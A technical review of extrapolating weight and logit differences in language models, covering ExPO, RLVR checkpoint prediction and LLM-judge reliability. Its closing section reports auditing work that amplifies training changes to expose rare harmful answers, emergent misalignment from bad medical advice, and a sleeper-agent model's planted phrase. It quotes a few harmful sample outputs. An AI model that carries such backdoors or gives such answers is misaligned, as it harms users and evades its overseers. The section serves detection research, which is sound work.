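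Calibration also works with an ordinary steering vector. When Jin and colleagues calibrated one in the same way on three traits in Qwen, it could reach 9 of 12 requested scores, with an average error of 8.2. An updated version of their special network could reach 11 of 12, with an average error of 6.2. The same procedure should work for α in a weight edit, but Perin and colleagues did not try to reach intermediate scores.

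### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4.1-mini produced the trait and coherence scores in all three studies that used the 0-to-100 scale. In the version that Jin and colleagues describe, the judge gives a rating as a single token, and the score is the average of the possible ratings z, weighted by the judge's probability for each:

score = Σ z·p(z) / Σ p(z)

A score of 50 can therefore mean that the judge put most of its probability on ratings near 50, or that it split its probability evenly between 0 and 100. An answer receives no score if the judge puts less than 25% of its probability on numbers, for example because it refuses to rate an offensive answer.

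The weight-editing study also used a judge at every stage, from filtering the answers used to build the steering vector to choosing α and scoring the result. If the judge mistakes a surface feature for the trait, the method will tend to amplify that feature, and the feature will raise the final scores.

Evidence on how well such judges agree with people is mixed. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between GPT-4.1-mini and three human experts on 200 responses, and a judge from another company did equally well. Contreras (2026) reports a much lower average correlation of 0.51 in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness.

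The first study deliberately covered the full range of each trait, which makes agreement easier, whereas Contreras compared the ordinary behaviour of different models. The human ratings in Contreras's study were also rather noisy. Judges are thus probably reliable for telling a score of 0 from one of 95, but less so for the differences of five or ten points that matter in calibration. Adding more judges may not help, because they can share a bias. In Contreras's study, for example, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

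A fluent answer can score well on coherence and still be false or dangerous. Trait scores can also become meaningless when the output is incoherent. When Perin and colleagues used the rival weight-editing method to suppress hallucination in Qwen, coherence fell to 0.09 out of 100, yet the output still received a hallucination score of 34.31.

Their tests without a judge mostly support the direction of the effects, but show smaller changes. Across six multiple-choice and similar measures in each model, 21 of 24 scores moved the expected way, and the three exceptions all concerned sycophancy about politics. Adding the hallucination edit to Llama raised the judge's score from 17.03 to 98.55 but lowered TruthfulQA accuracy only from 37.58% to 35.01%. Qwen's accuracy fell much further, from 47.98% to 28.27%. Llama could apparently still pick out a true answer about as often as before, even though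 it invented facts in nearly everything it wrote.

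## Extending preference training without more training

A weight difference can also come from training meant to improve a model's answers in general. Developers usually fine-tune a chat model in two rounds. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good example answers. The second, preference training, uses comparisons between two answers to the same question. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods penalize large departures from the model as it was before preference training.

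Preference training changes the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning does. In Zephyr-7B, an open model, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 0.988, while preference training with DPO moved them only 0.036. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, reasoned that such a small change could be made larger without breaking the model. Their method, ExPO, starts from the preference-trained model and moves the weights further in the direction that preference training took them. It needs only the two models' weights, with no new data or training.

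### Deriving the formula

Let θ₀ be the weights after supervised fine-tuning and θ₁ the weights after preference training. Suppose θ₁ lies on a straight line between θ₀ and some better model θ₂, a fraction γ of the way along:

θ₁ = (1 − γ)θ₀ + γθ₂

Solving for θ₂, and writing α for 1/γ − 1, gives

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

An α of 0.3 means training had covered 77% of the distance to the better model, and an α of 8 means it had covered 11%. Since λ = 1 + α, these are multipliers of 1.3 and 9. All values below are on the λ scale.

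The algebra guarantees nothing, because any point beyond θ₁ fits this formula. The real claim is that one of those points is better. To support it, Zheng and colleagues apply a first-order approximation to ω, a score for how well the model's answers match human preferences:

ω(θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)) ≈ ω(θ₀) + λ[ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀)]

Training raised the score, so the bracket is positive and the predicted score keeps rising past λ = 1. Because the approximation is linear, it has no maximum and can't be used to choose a stopping point. It predicts only that a small enough step past the trained model will help, so the step size has to be found by search.

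As a check, the researchers built models at points between λ = 0 and λ = 1 and scored their answers with two reward models. The scores rose steadily with λ. This is limited evidence that they would keep rising past λ = 1. If training had already found the best point on the line, the scores would still have risen up to λ = 1, but ExPO could not have improved on them. For example, a score of 2λ − λ² rises from λ = 0 to λ = 1 and then falls.

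There is a reason to expect that training stops short, which is the penalty for moving away from the start. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, set out the argument for logits. If r is the reward for an answer y, β the strength of the penalty and p₀ the earlier model's probability, the ideal result of training is

p₁(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Multiplying the change in log-probability by λ gives p₀(y)·exp(λr(y)/β), the same result as training with the penalty divided by λ. A multiplier of 2 is therefore equivalent to training with half the penalty. The equivalence is exact only for the probabilities of whole answers. Scaling logits one token at a time approximates it, and scaling weights adds a further approximation.

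### Searching for the distance

For their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues started from Zephyr's fine-tuned weights and ran DPO for 10%, 20% or 40% of the usual 478 steps. They used the released Zephyr model as the fully trained version. To choose λ, they had the model at each candidate value answer 1,000 instructions, scored the answers with a reward model, and kept the value with the highest average score.

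They then tested the chosen models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Share of DPO steps | Best λ | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
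| 40% | 1.5 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

These win rates come from an earlier generation of models, but comparing the rows is still useful. The model with 20% of the training and a multiplier of 3.5 had a win rate four points higher than the fully trained model. Training and search together took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the full run.

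The best multipliers differ widely, but the resulting distances from the starting weights may not. If DPO moved the weights at a constant rate in a constant direction, the four best points would lie at 90%, 70%, 60% and 130% of a full run. Real training is less regular, so these figures are only a rough guide to where to start a search.

It is easy to amplify too much. For the model given 40% of the training, λ = 1.5 was the best value tried, but λ = 1.6 scored below the model with no amplification. At larger values, answers became gibberish or never ended.

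More aggressive training was not a substitute for extrapolation. The model trained for 20% of the steps had a reward score of 4.37, which ExPO raised to 6.08. Doubling the learning rate raised the starting score to 5.20, but extrapolation then reached only 5.54. With AdaGrad, a slower optimizer, the trained model scored 3.42, but extrapolating with a multiplier of 16 raised this to 6.25, the best result. A model's score before extrapolation is therefore a poor guide to how far it can usefully be extrapolated.

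### Where extrapolation helped and where it failed

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to 12 finished models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. All 12 improved, by 0.3 to 4.5 points in length-controlled win rate. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, the gains were 0.02 to 0.37. The smallest of these could easily be due to chance. The search covered only λ from 1.1 to 1.5, and 1.5 was the best value tested for seven models, so a better value may lie above 1.5.

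Of 14 further models trained with seven other preference methods, 13 had a higher reward score at some λ in the same range. The researchers chose λ using the same reward model and instructions as for this result, which makes finding an improvement more likely. Some improvements were tiny, such as a rise from 4.71 to 4.73.

Extrapolation made the output of Storm-7B, which had been through three rounds of DPO, collapse even at λ = 1.1, perhaps because the model had already overfitted to its reward model. Zheng and colleagues also tried extrapolating from a pretrained model through its supervised fine-tuned version. This usually didn't help, and some of the resulting models could not end an answer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning moves the weights too far for a first-order approximation to hold.

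Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had more success extrapolating along the same kind of line in *Extrapolation Merging*. They fine-tuned four base models on 52,000 instructions each, took two checkpoints from every run, and extrapolated from the base model. For seven of the eight checkpoints, some λ between 1.1 and 1.5 raised the average test score. However, they chose λ using the same tests whose scores they reported. The averages can also mislead. One Qwen2-7B checkpoint's average rose from 67.60 to 70.92, but the entire gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 41.62% to 58.26%, because changes on the other four tests cancelled out.

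The two results may differ because they come from different kinds of tests. Most of Lin and colleagues' tests have a short correct answer, so a model can score well on them even if it has trouble holding a conversation or ending its response at the right point.

Lin and colleagues also found that extrapolation worsened the harm done by fine-tuning. On a test of knowledge in Chinese, fine-tuning had lowered the same Qwen2-7B checkpoint's score from 83.10% to 80.68%, and extrapolation lowered it further, to 79.93%. Where fine-tuning had helped, scores tended to rise and then fall as λ grew. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they extrapolated reinforcement-learning checkpoints.

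More recently, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, found no benefit from applying ExPO to versions of Qwen3-4B that they had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Average accuracy went from 46.0% to 45.8% in mathematics and from 61.2% to 61.0% in code. When they averaged the two trained models and extrapolated from the average, the result scored a point lower in mathematics than the mathematics model and 1.4 points higher in code than the code model. They describe the method as "lacking good controllability". Their rewards came from checking answers, not from preferences, so these results don't contradict the earlier gains, but they do limit how far those gains generalize.

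Yang and colleagues had better results from training a model to match amplified logits. At λ = 1.25, this method beat the mathematics model by 2.0 points and the code model by 0.9, but raising λ to 1.5 could worsen results. Unlike ExPO, it requires another round of training.

### Habits that grow with the score

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that people and reward models favour longer answers even when the quality is equal. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train Zephyr, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. DPO may exaggerate such a difference. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that the DPO loss is larger for pairs in which the preferred answer is longer, so training concentrates on those pairs.

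Suppose the reward is r = q + c·n, where q is quality, n is length in tokens and c is the reward per token. Amplification replaces r with λr = λq + λc·n, which strengthens the preferences for quality and length by the same factor. In an invented example, a padded answer loses 1 point for quality and gains 1.2 for length, for a net advantage of 0.2. If both answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.2, the trained model picks the padded one 73% of the time, and 88% of the time at λ = 2.

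ExPO made answers much longer. The multipliers that the reward model scored highest raised average length from 262 to 541 tokens for the model with 10% of the training, and from 294 to 567 for the one with 20%. Across the 12 finished models, the ordinary win rate rose by an average of 4.4 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 2.1. Correcting for the judge's bias toward longer answers therefore removes about half of the apparent improvement.

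Longer answers do not fully explain the higher scores, though. Zheng and colleagues trained some models first on the pairs with the largest length differences. After 10% of the steps, such a model wrote 770 tokens per answer and scored 4.62, while the normally trained model, once extrapolated, scored 5.82 with much shorter answers. Extrapolating the biased model raised its score only to 4.69, and after 40% of the steps no multiplier improved the score. Extrapolating along a biased direction thus seems to help less.

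Which habit grows depends on the preference data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that DPO on GPT-4o's preferences produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on a simpler rule based on model size. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge usually chose the shorter answer, and one DPO run cut the median answer to 75 characters. Answers still got shorter when the data was restricted to pairs of nearly equal length, because the casual style the judge preferred tends to be brief. Neither experiment used extrapolation, but the first-order argument implies that it would push each model further in the direction its training had already moved it.

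Zhu and colleagues provide a test of amplified DPO in logits instead of weights. They added one layer to each of four models, trained only that layer, and then doubled its effect on the logits:

| Model, λ = 1 → λ = 2 | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.93% → 14.92% | 11.53% → 12.01% | 6.36 → 6.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.86% → 21.09% | 20.45% → 20.90% | 7.13 → 7.04 |
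| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.50% → 10.38% | 9.13% → 7.15% | 6.59 → 6.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.83% → 35.35% | 25.74% → 30.99% | 6.70 → 5.58 |

Most of the gain in both Llama models disappears after controlling for response length. Qwen2.5-7B improved with or without length control but got worse at answering follow-up questions. This decline began below λ = 1, and the second-turn score was already down to 7.53 at λ = 0.5. When Zhu and colleagues instead applied ordinary DPO to all of Qwen2.5-7B, doubling the resulting logit change raised the second-turn score from 7.80 to 8.28. Training a single layer therefore seems to have caused the damage to follow-up answers, and amplification made it worse.

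Preference training can also lower scores on unrelated tests, an effect known as the alignment tax. Zheng and colleagues found that ExPO usually increased this effect. In the partly trained Zephyr models, DPO had raised scores on TruthfulQA and lowered them on GSM8K, and ExPO amplified both changes. The additional drop was usually smaller in the 12 finished models.

### Would a random change do as well?

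Zheng and colleagues did not compare ExPO with random weight changes of the same size. The comparison matters because they tried several models and kept the best, and picking the best of several random changes can also improve results. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that adds random noise to pretrained weights and selects the versions that do well on a task. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) recovered the same gains by adding a fixed random bias to the logits instead of changing the weights.

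*BUMP* (2026) suggests a suitable control, although its experiments used small image classifiers. The experimenters took the difference between two models and flipped its sign at each weight with probability one half, which kept the size of every change and scrambled only the direction. Moving toward the scrambled model changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, with no significant gain.

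The same control would take little compute for ExPO. It would probably not change the conclusion much for the partly trained Zephyr models, whose win rate rose from 8.6% to 22.7% with about five tries. The control matters more for finished models that gained less than a point. Those models would also need to be compared at lower sampling temperatures, because the researchers sampled every model at 0.7.

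## Predicting later reinforcement-learning checkpoints

The arithmetic behind ExPO also works within a single training run. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and extending the line through two early checkpoints gives an estimate of a later one. A good estimate would save a lot of computation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Steps are Informative* that one run takes about 3,800 GPU-hours for a model with only 1.5 billion weights. Their January 2026 paper is the first version of *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*.

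These runs use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. At each step, the model writes several answers, often 8 or 16, to every problem in a batch. The program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, the most common algorithm in these studies, then compares each reward R with the others for the same problem:

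advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO changes the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero.

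### Do the weights move in straight lines?

Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on math problems, sampled 0.1% of the weights in each layer, and fitted a straight line to each weight's values over the run. They measured the fit with

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − fitted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the fit is no better than always guessing the mean. Most values were around 0.9, and about 80% were above 0.7. These figures exclude weights that hardly changed.

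Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model write 64 answers to each question in AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They then calculated the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token in those answers. These log-probabilities also changed almost linearly across checkpoints, with R² values centred near 0.9.

The revised paper covers 12 reinforcement-learning runs using three algorithms and models of up to 32 billion weights. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and from 0.73 to 0.84 for token log-probabilities. In a supervised fine-tuning run, the medians were 0.43 and 0.34. That run also used a different dataset and a learning rate at least 100 times as high, so the type of training may not be the only reason for the difference.

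Wang and colleagues attribute the straight lines to small learning rates and large batches, which keep the average gradient stable. They also credit Adam, an optimizer that evens out the size of updates. Adam can't be essential, though, because the weights still had a median R² of 0.81 in a run with a simpler optimizer.

A straight line can fit a weight's path closely over a finished run and still predict later checkpoints poorly. For example, if a weight's distance from its starting value grows with the square root of the training step, the weight slows down throughout the run, yet a straight line fits its path with an R² of 0.96. Extending that line to three times the length of the run would overestimate that distance by 54%.

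Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the main component of each weight update over the first 10 checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, meaning the line predicted worse than the mean of the five real values would have. This is a harsh test, because weights move little over five checkpoints and much of that movement is noise. Still, it shows that the high R² values for whole runs are a poor guide to how well a line predicts the next stretch of training.

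### How far the line can go

To predict the weights at step t′ from checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁, Wang and colleagues use

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β(W(t₁) − W(t₀)), where β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

Here β is the multiplier λ. In the main example, the checkpoints are from steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on AIME24 rose as the target step increased, peaked at nearly 36% for step 900, where β = 3, and then fell. Ordinary training reached 34.9% at step 800 and 38.3% at step 1,200, so the predicted checkpoint was about as good as a real one from the same stage. Extrapolating from two later checkpoints also produced a rise and then a fall in accuracy.

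Errors grow with β for two reasons. If the checkpoint at t₁ is off the underlying trend by an amount e, and t₀ is the exact starting point, the prediction is off by βe. The path may also curve. If a weight changes by a·t + ½c·t² after t steps, the line through steps 0 and t₁ misses the later value by

½c·t₁²·β(β − 1)

The factor β(β − 1) is 2 at β = 2, 6 at β = 3 and 20 at β = 5. The distance travelled along the useful trend grows only in proportion to β, so the errors eventually outweigh the benefit.

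One remedy is to correct the direction regularly. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones. After 180 real steps, the model scored above 38% on AIME24, a level that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach. Including the 900 extrapolated steps, the total was 1,080, so an extrapolated step helped about as much as a real one. A more cautious schedule, with 100 of each, took 900 real steps to reach 40% and was only 1.6 times as fast as ordinary training.

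Raising the learning rate tenfold did not have the same benefit and lowered AIME24 accuracy from 42% to 32%. According to Wang and colleagues, the gradient at any one step is mostly noise, and its correlation with the main direction of training is below 0.03. Twenty real steps average out some of this noise before the extrapolation enlarges what is left.

Chen and colleagues did not find the same advantage from alternating real and extrapolated steps. After 250 training steps, this method averaged 22.7% accuracy on five math tests in a 7B model and 26.2% in a 14B model, compared with 23.1% and 26.3% for ordinary training. Their own method, NExt, trains a small neural network on the early checkpoints to predict the change over the next 50 steps, multiplies the prediction by 1.5, and resumes real training. It reached 24.2% and 28.3%, slightly above the scores for 400 steps of ordinary training.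 Multipliers between 0.5 and 2.5 all improved on the last real checkpoint, but larger ones gave erratic results.

### Extending outputs instead of weights

The same formula can extrapolate the two checkpoints' logits instead of their weights. This roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text, because both models have to run, while extrapolating weights produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original.

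Wang and colleagues got their best results by extrapolating logits, which beat continued training by up to 3%. They suggest this method continues the trend from the stable part of the run and avoids problems that appear later. One is entropy collapse, in which the model becomes so sure of each next token that its attempts at a task hardly differ. The weights stopped moving linearly around the same time, but it is unclear which came first.

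Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found the opposite ranking. In all three models they tested, extrapolated weights scored 3.6 to 5.5 points higher than extrapolated logits on MATH, a large set of competition problems. The results may differ because the extrapolations had different purposes. Wei and colleagues predicted the end of a run from only its first 15% to 20%, which needs a large multiplier, while Wang and colleagues used logits to go beyond the point where training becomes unstable.

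### Keeping only the main direction

Wei and colleagues' method, RELEX, removes some of the noise before extending the line. It builds on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), in which Cai, Cao and colleagues kept only the largest rank-one component of each matrix's weight difference and scaled it up to the size of the full difference. Adding this to the original model recovered, on average, over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

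Enlarging the component is a form of amplification. In one group of reinforcement-learning results, the largest component was 19% of the size of the full difference, so it had to be multiplied by about five to match. Cai and colleagues varied the component's strength and found that accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of the full size. If the same 19% applies, that is still about 3.6 times the component's original strength.

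The procedure failed after supervised fine-tuning, producing a model with only 2.5% of the fully trained model's accuracy on a math test. Fine-tuning had changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as reinforcement learning had, so the enlarged component probably ruined the model.

Cai and colleagues also used these components to predict later checkpoints, with a method called AlphaRL. Using the first 40% of one run, it produced a model with an average score of 53.3%, compared with 46.3% for the actual 40% checkpoint and 53.4% after full training. However, the method fits the components to each checkpoint's accuracy relative to the fully trained model, then extrapolates to a relative accuracy of 1. A developer who had not finished the run would have to guess the final accuracy.

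RELEX needs no accuracy scores to make its prediction. For each weight matrix, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the starting weights W₀ from the weights at every early step t, and write each difference Δₜ as one long row of numbers.
2. Stack the rows and use singular value decomposition to find v, the direction of length 1 that accounts for most of the movement.
3. Calculate the coefficient cₜ = Δₜ·v, which is how far the matrix has moved along v by step t.
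4. Fit a line, c(t) = at + b, to these coefficients.
5. For a later step T, add (aT + b)v to W₀.

For example, if the coefficients are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 at steps 25, 50 and 75, the line rises by 0.02 per step, and the predicted coefficient at step 500 is 10. Wei and colleagues call v a "rank-1" direction, but it covers every entry in the matrix and can change the matrix's output in many directions, so it is not a rank-one change in the sense used for Cai and colleagues' components.

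The researchers trained three models for 500 steps with GRPO. RELEX used the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest. These are the accuracies on MATH, with the other methods using the same share of the run:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Full training, 500 steps | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
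| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Weight extrapolation | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| AlphaRL | 67.3% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

RELEX saved 80% to 85% of the training steps and nearly matched the full run. Averaged over MATH and five other tests, it scored 1.6 and 0.7 points higher than full training in the two smaller models and 0.9 points lower in the largest. Some of the other tests are too small to separate the methods. On a 30-problem contest with eight attempts per problem, a two-point lead is a difference of about five correct answers out of 240.

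Most of the improvement happens early in training, so extrapolation to later steps had to supply only the remainder. RELEX's prediction for step 100, just past the 75 steps it had used, scored 67.8% in the 1.5B model, achieving 84% of the full run's gain. The equivalent share for Qwen3-4B is 73%.

Wei and colleagues also tried early windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps. For the two smaller models, the main results use the window that gave the best score at step 500. With the other windows, the 1.5B model scored 70.4% to 70.9% and Qwen3-4B scored 83.7% to 85.0%, so the apparent tie with full training depends partly on choosing the best window.

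Changing the other parts of the method made less difference, except when a cubic curve replaced the straight line. In the 1.5B model, keeping five or ten directions instead of one lowered the score at step 500 by about a point. Replacing the straight line with a small neural network gave a score of 72.1%, slightly better than RELEX. The cubic curve fitted the early coefficients but predicted later ones so poorly that accuracy fell to 17.8% at step 200 and 0.1% at step 500.

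### Where RELEX fails

Wei and colleagues say that RELEX can use the first 50 steps to predict as far as step 1,000 "with continued improvement". Their own results contradict this. With a 50-step window, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500:

| Model | Steps used | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
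| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

At step 1,000, the 8B model with the shorter window did much worse than it had with no training. A longer window prevented this decline in the 8B model but worsened it in Qwen3-4B. No known method predicts which window will suit a model, so developers have to test several and check whether performance drops.

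The predicted weights were also quite different from the real ones. Wei and colleagues compared the predicted and real weight differences in the 1.5B model, using the 75-step window. The cosine between them fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500. Over the same steps, the predicted difference went from 1.26 to 2.70 times as long as the real one. If training had moved the weights in a straight line, all four figures would be close to 1.

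The reported values are much closer to what random steps would produce. In a space with millions of dimensions, each random step is almost perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The main direction of the first 75 steps would have a cosine of about 0.90 with the total movement at step 75, and later steps would add almost nothing along it. By step 500, the cosine would fall to 0.90 × √(75/500), or 0.35, which matches the reported value. A line fitted to the first 75 steps would overestimate the real distance at step 500 by a factor of about 2.5.

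For the same reason, the coefficient's nearly straight path is weak evidence. Wei and colleagues report an R² above 0.98 for most matrices, but a purely random path's coefficient along its own main direction would have an R² of about 0.96.

Accuracy kept rising as RELEX moved the weights further along v, so training was not random. More likely, v contains a small, steady trend that improves the answers, and most of the other movement barely affects the score. If so, RELEX would be finding a different model that scores about as well as the later checkpoint, rather than predicting that checkpoint.

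### Does the text match as well as the score?

Most of these experiments measured only accuracy, but two models can have the same accuracy and write very different answers. Forecasting the answers would be more useful for some purposes, such as early warning of harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues measured how token probabilities changed during training. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely. The probabilities of tokens in calculations hardly changed. This suggests that training mainly affected when the model stops to check or change its approach. However, the researchers scored the same fixed answers at every checkpoint, so the results only show how the probabilities of tokens in those answers changed. When the model generates a new answer, a small change in the probability of "wait" can change the text that follows.

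Cai and colleagues give one example of generated text. On a geometry problem, the original model gave the wrong area, 32/3. The fully trained model and the version with only rank-one changes both began "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and reached the correct answer, 8, though their final calculations differed. The rank-one version had evidently picked up the trained model's style as well as its accuracy, at least on this problem.

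The most detailed evidence comes from *Correctness vs Efficiency* by Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of ExPO. They trained copies of the same model on competitive programming with looser or stricter rewards. Under the loosest reward, a program only had to pass the tests with small inputs, so a slow, brute-force program could earn it. Under the strictest, a program had to pass every test. They then varied the weights along the line through these two models, using a multiplier α that is 0 at the loosely trained model and 1 at the strictly trained one.

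The line joins the ends of two separate runs, so this experiment does not test forecasts of later training, but it shows how much the output can change while the score stays the same.

A 32B model solved almost the same share of hard problems at every α from −0.5 to 1.5. As α rose, fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers. A program that runs out of time may also have a bug, so the researchers reran those programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model check the ones that still didn't finish. Between 5% and 32% of the failures turned out to be incorrect programs, but the shift from resource failures to wrong answers remained.

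At α = 2, the correct programs also ran faster, averaging 1.14 times the speed of those from the strictly trained model across 141 problems that both models solved. On problems where the strictly trained model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast. A language model that compared the faster programs with the slower ones attributed nearly half of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure.

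The set of solved problems also changed with α. The model solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every value of α, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some values. Neighbouring values shared more than 80% of their solved problems, but the two ends of the range shared only about 55%. Some of this turnover is chance, since the model had ten attempts at each problem, but chance would affect neighbouring values just as much. Comparing which problems a predicted checkpoint and a real one solve would therefore test RELEX much more strictly than comparing how many they solve.

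Zheng and colleagues made use of this variety by dividing 250 attempts per problem among five models along the line, including extrapolated ones. The share of problems with at least one correct program was 3.3% higher than with the best single model. They chose the five models using the same problems, so the real benefit is probably smaller. On newer problems, a group chosen in advance helped only when the number of attempts was large.

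At more extreme values of α, the share of solved problems fell, mainly because the model ran out of tokens before finishing a program. A 7B model could not be extrapolated as far, and below α = −1 most of its failures were outputs that the testing software could not read as a program.

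## Amplifying what training changed to find rare behaviour

A forecast of harmful answers has to include answers that a model gives only rarely. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing even one. In August 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire proposed making such answers easier to find by amplifying whatever the latest round of training changed. Their method leaves the weights alone and changes the logits:

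amplified = after + α(after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the logits for the same text from the model before and after training, and the multiplier λ is 1 + α.

### How the formula changes a probability

Taking the exponential of an amplified logit, as softmax does, gives

exp(after) × [exp(after)/exp(before)]^α

Each model's ordinary probabilities are its own exponentials divided by their total, which is the same for every token. Replacing the exponentials with probabilities therefore changes every token's value by the same factor, and that factor disappears when softmax makes the probabilities sum to one. The result is

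p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after/p_before)^α

So a token's amplified probability depends on both its current probability and how much training changed that probability. Suppose training raised one token's probability from 0.01% to 1%, a ratio of 100, and a single other token has the rest of the probability. At α = 0.3, the rare token's value is 0.01 × 100^0.3, or 0.040, compared with 0.987 for the other token, so its probability is about 4%. At α = 1, its value is 0.01 × 100, or 1, compared with 0.980, so its probability is about 50%.

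These increases multiply across the tokens of an answer. If amplification makes each of three tokens in a row four times as likely, the whole sequence becomes 64 times as likely.

Swapping the roles of the two models steers output away from a behaviour. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that moves the logits of an ordinary protein-generating model away from those of one fine-tuned on toxic proteins.

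### Three tests on small models

Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of training:

| Model | Behaviour | α | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Harmful answer after training on 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A "sleeper agent" from Cadenza Labs | Planted phrase without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

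The medical test concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study this by training on only bad examples. Goodfire mixed good and bad medical advice in various proportions, which is closer to how bad data would appear in a real training set. It then asked each model what to do about a husband the user was fed up with, and a language model judged the answers.

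Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, with the largest increase when bad advice was scarce. With the 5% mixture, a tester would need about 90 amplified answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, compared with 30,000 ordinary answers. But each amplified answer takes roughly twice as much computation.

The judge counted a wide range of answers as harmful. One of the published answers suggested getting a gun, but another only suggested becoming friends with the husband before leaving. The judge was also checking specifically for harm. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would see every change that training made and might miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that two other methods of comparing models missed the misalignment in a Qwen model of this kind, and instead detected shorter, less detailed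 answers and occasional repetition.

In the OLMo test, Goodfire amplified an early checkpoint to see what the rest of a reinforcement-learning run would do. The prompt, from a collection of real user conversations, was a request for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. The model refused all 50,000 times before the run and again after 5% of it. It complied once in 300 tries after 30% of the run, and once in 100 at the end. Amplifying the 5% checkpoint raised compliance to 1 in 25, with answers such as "Your birthday is meaningless; save your money."

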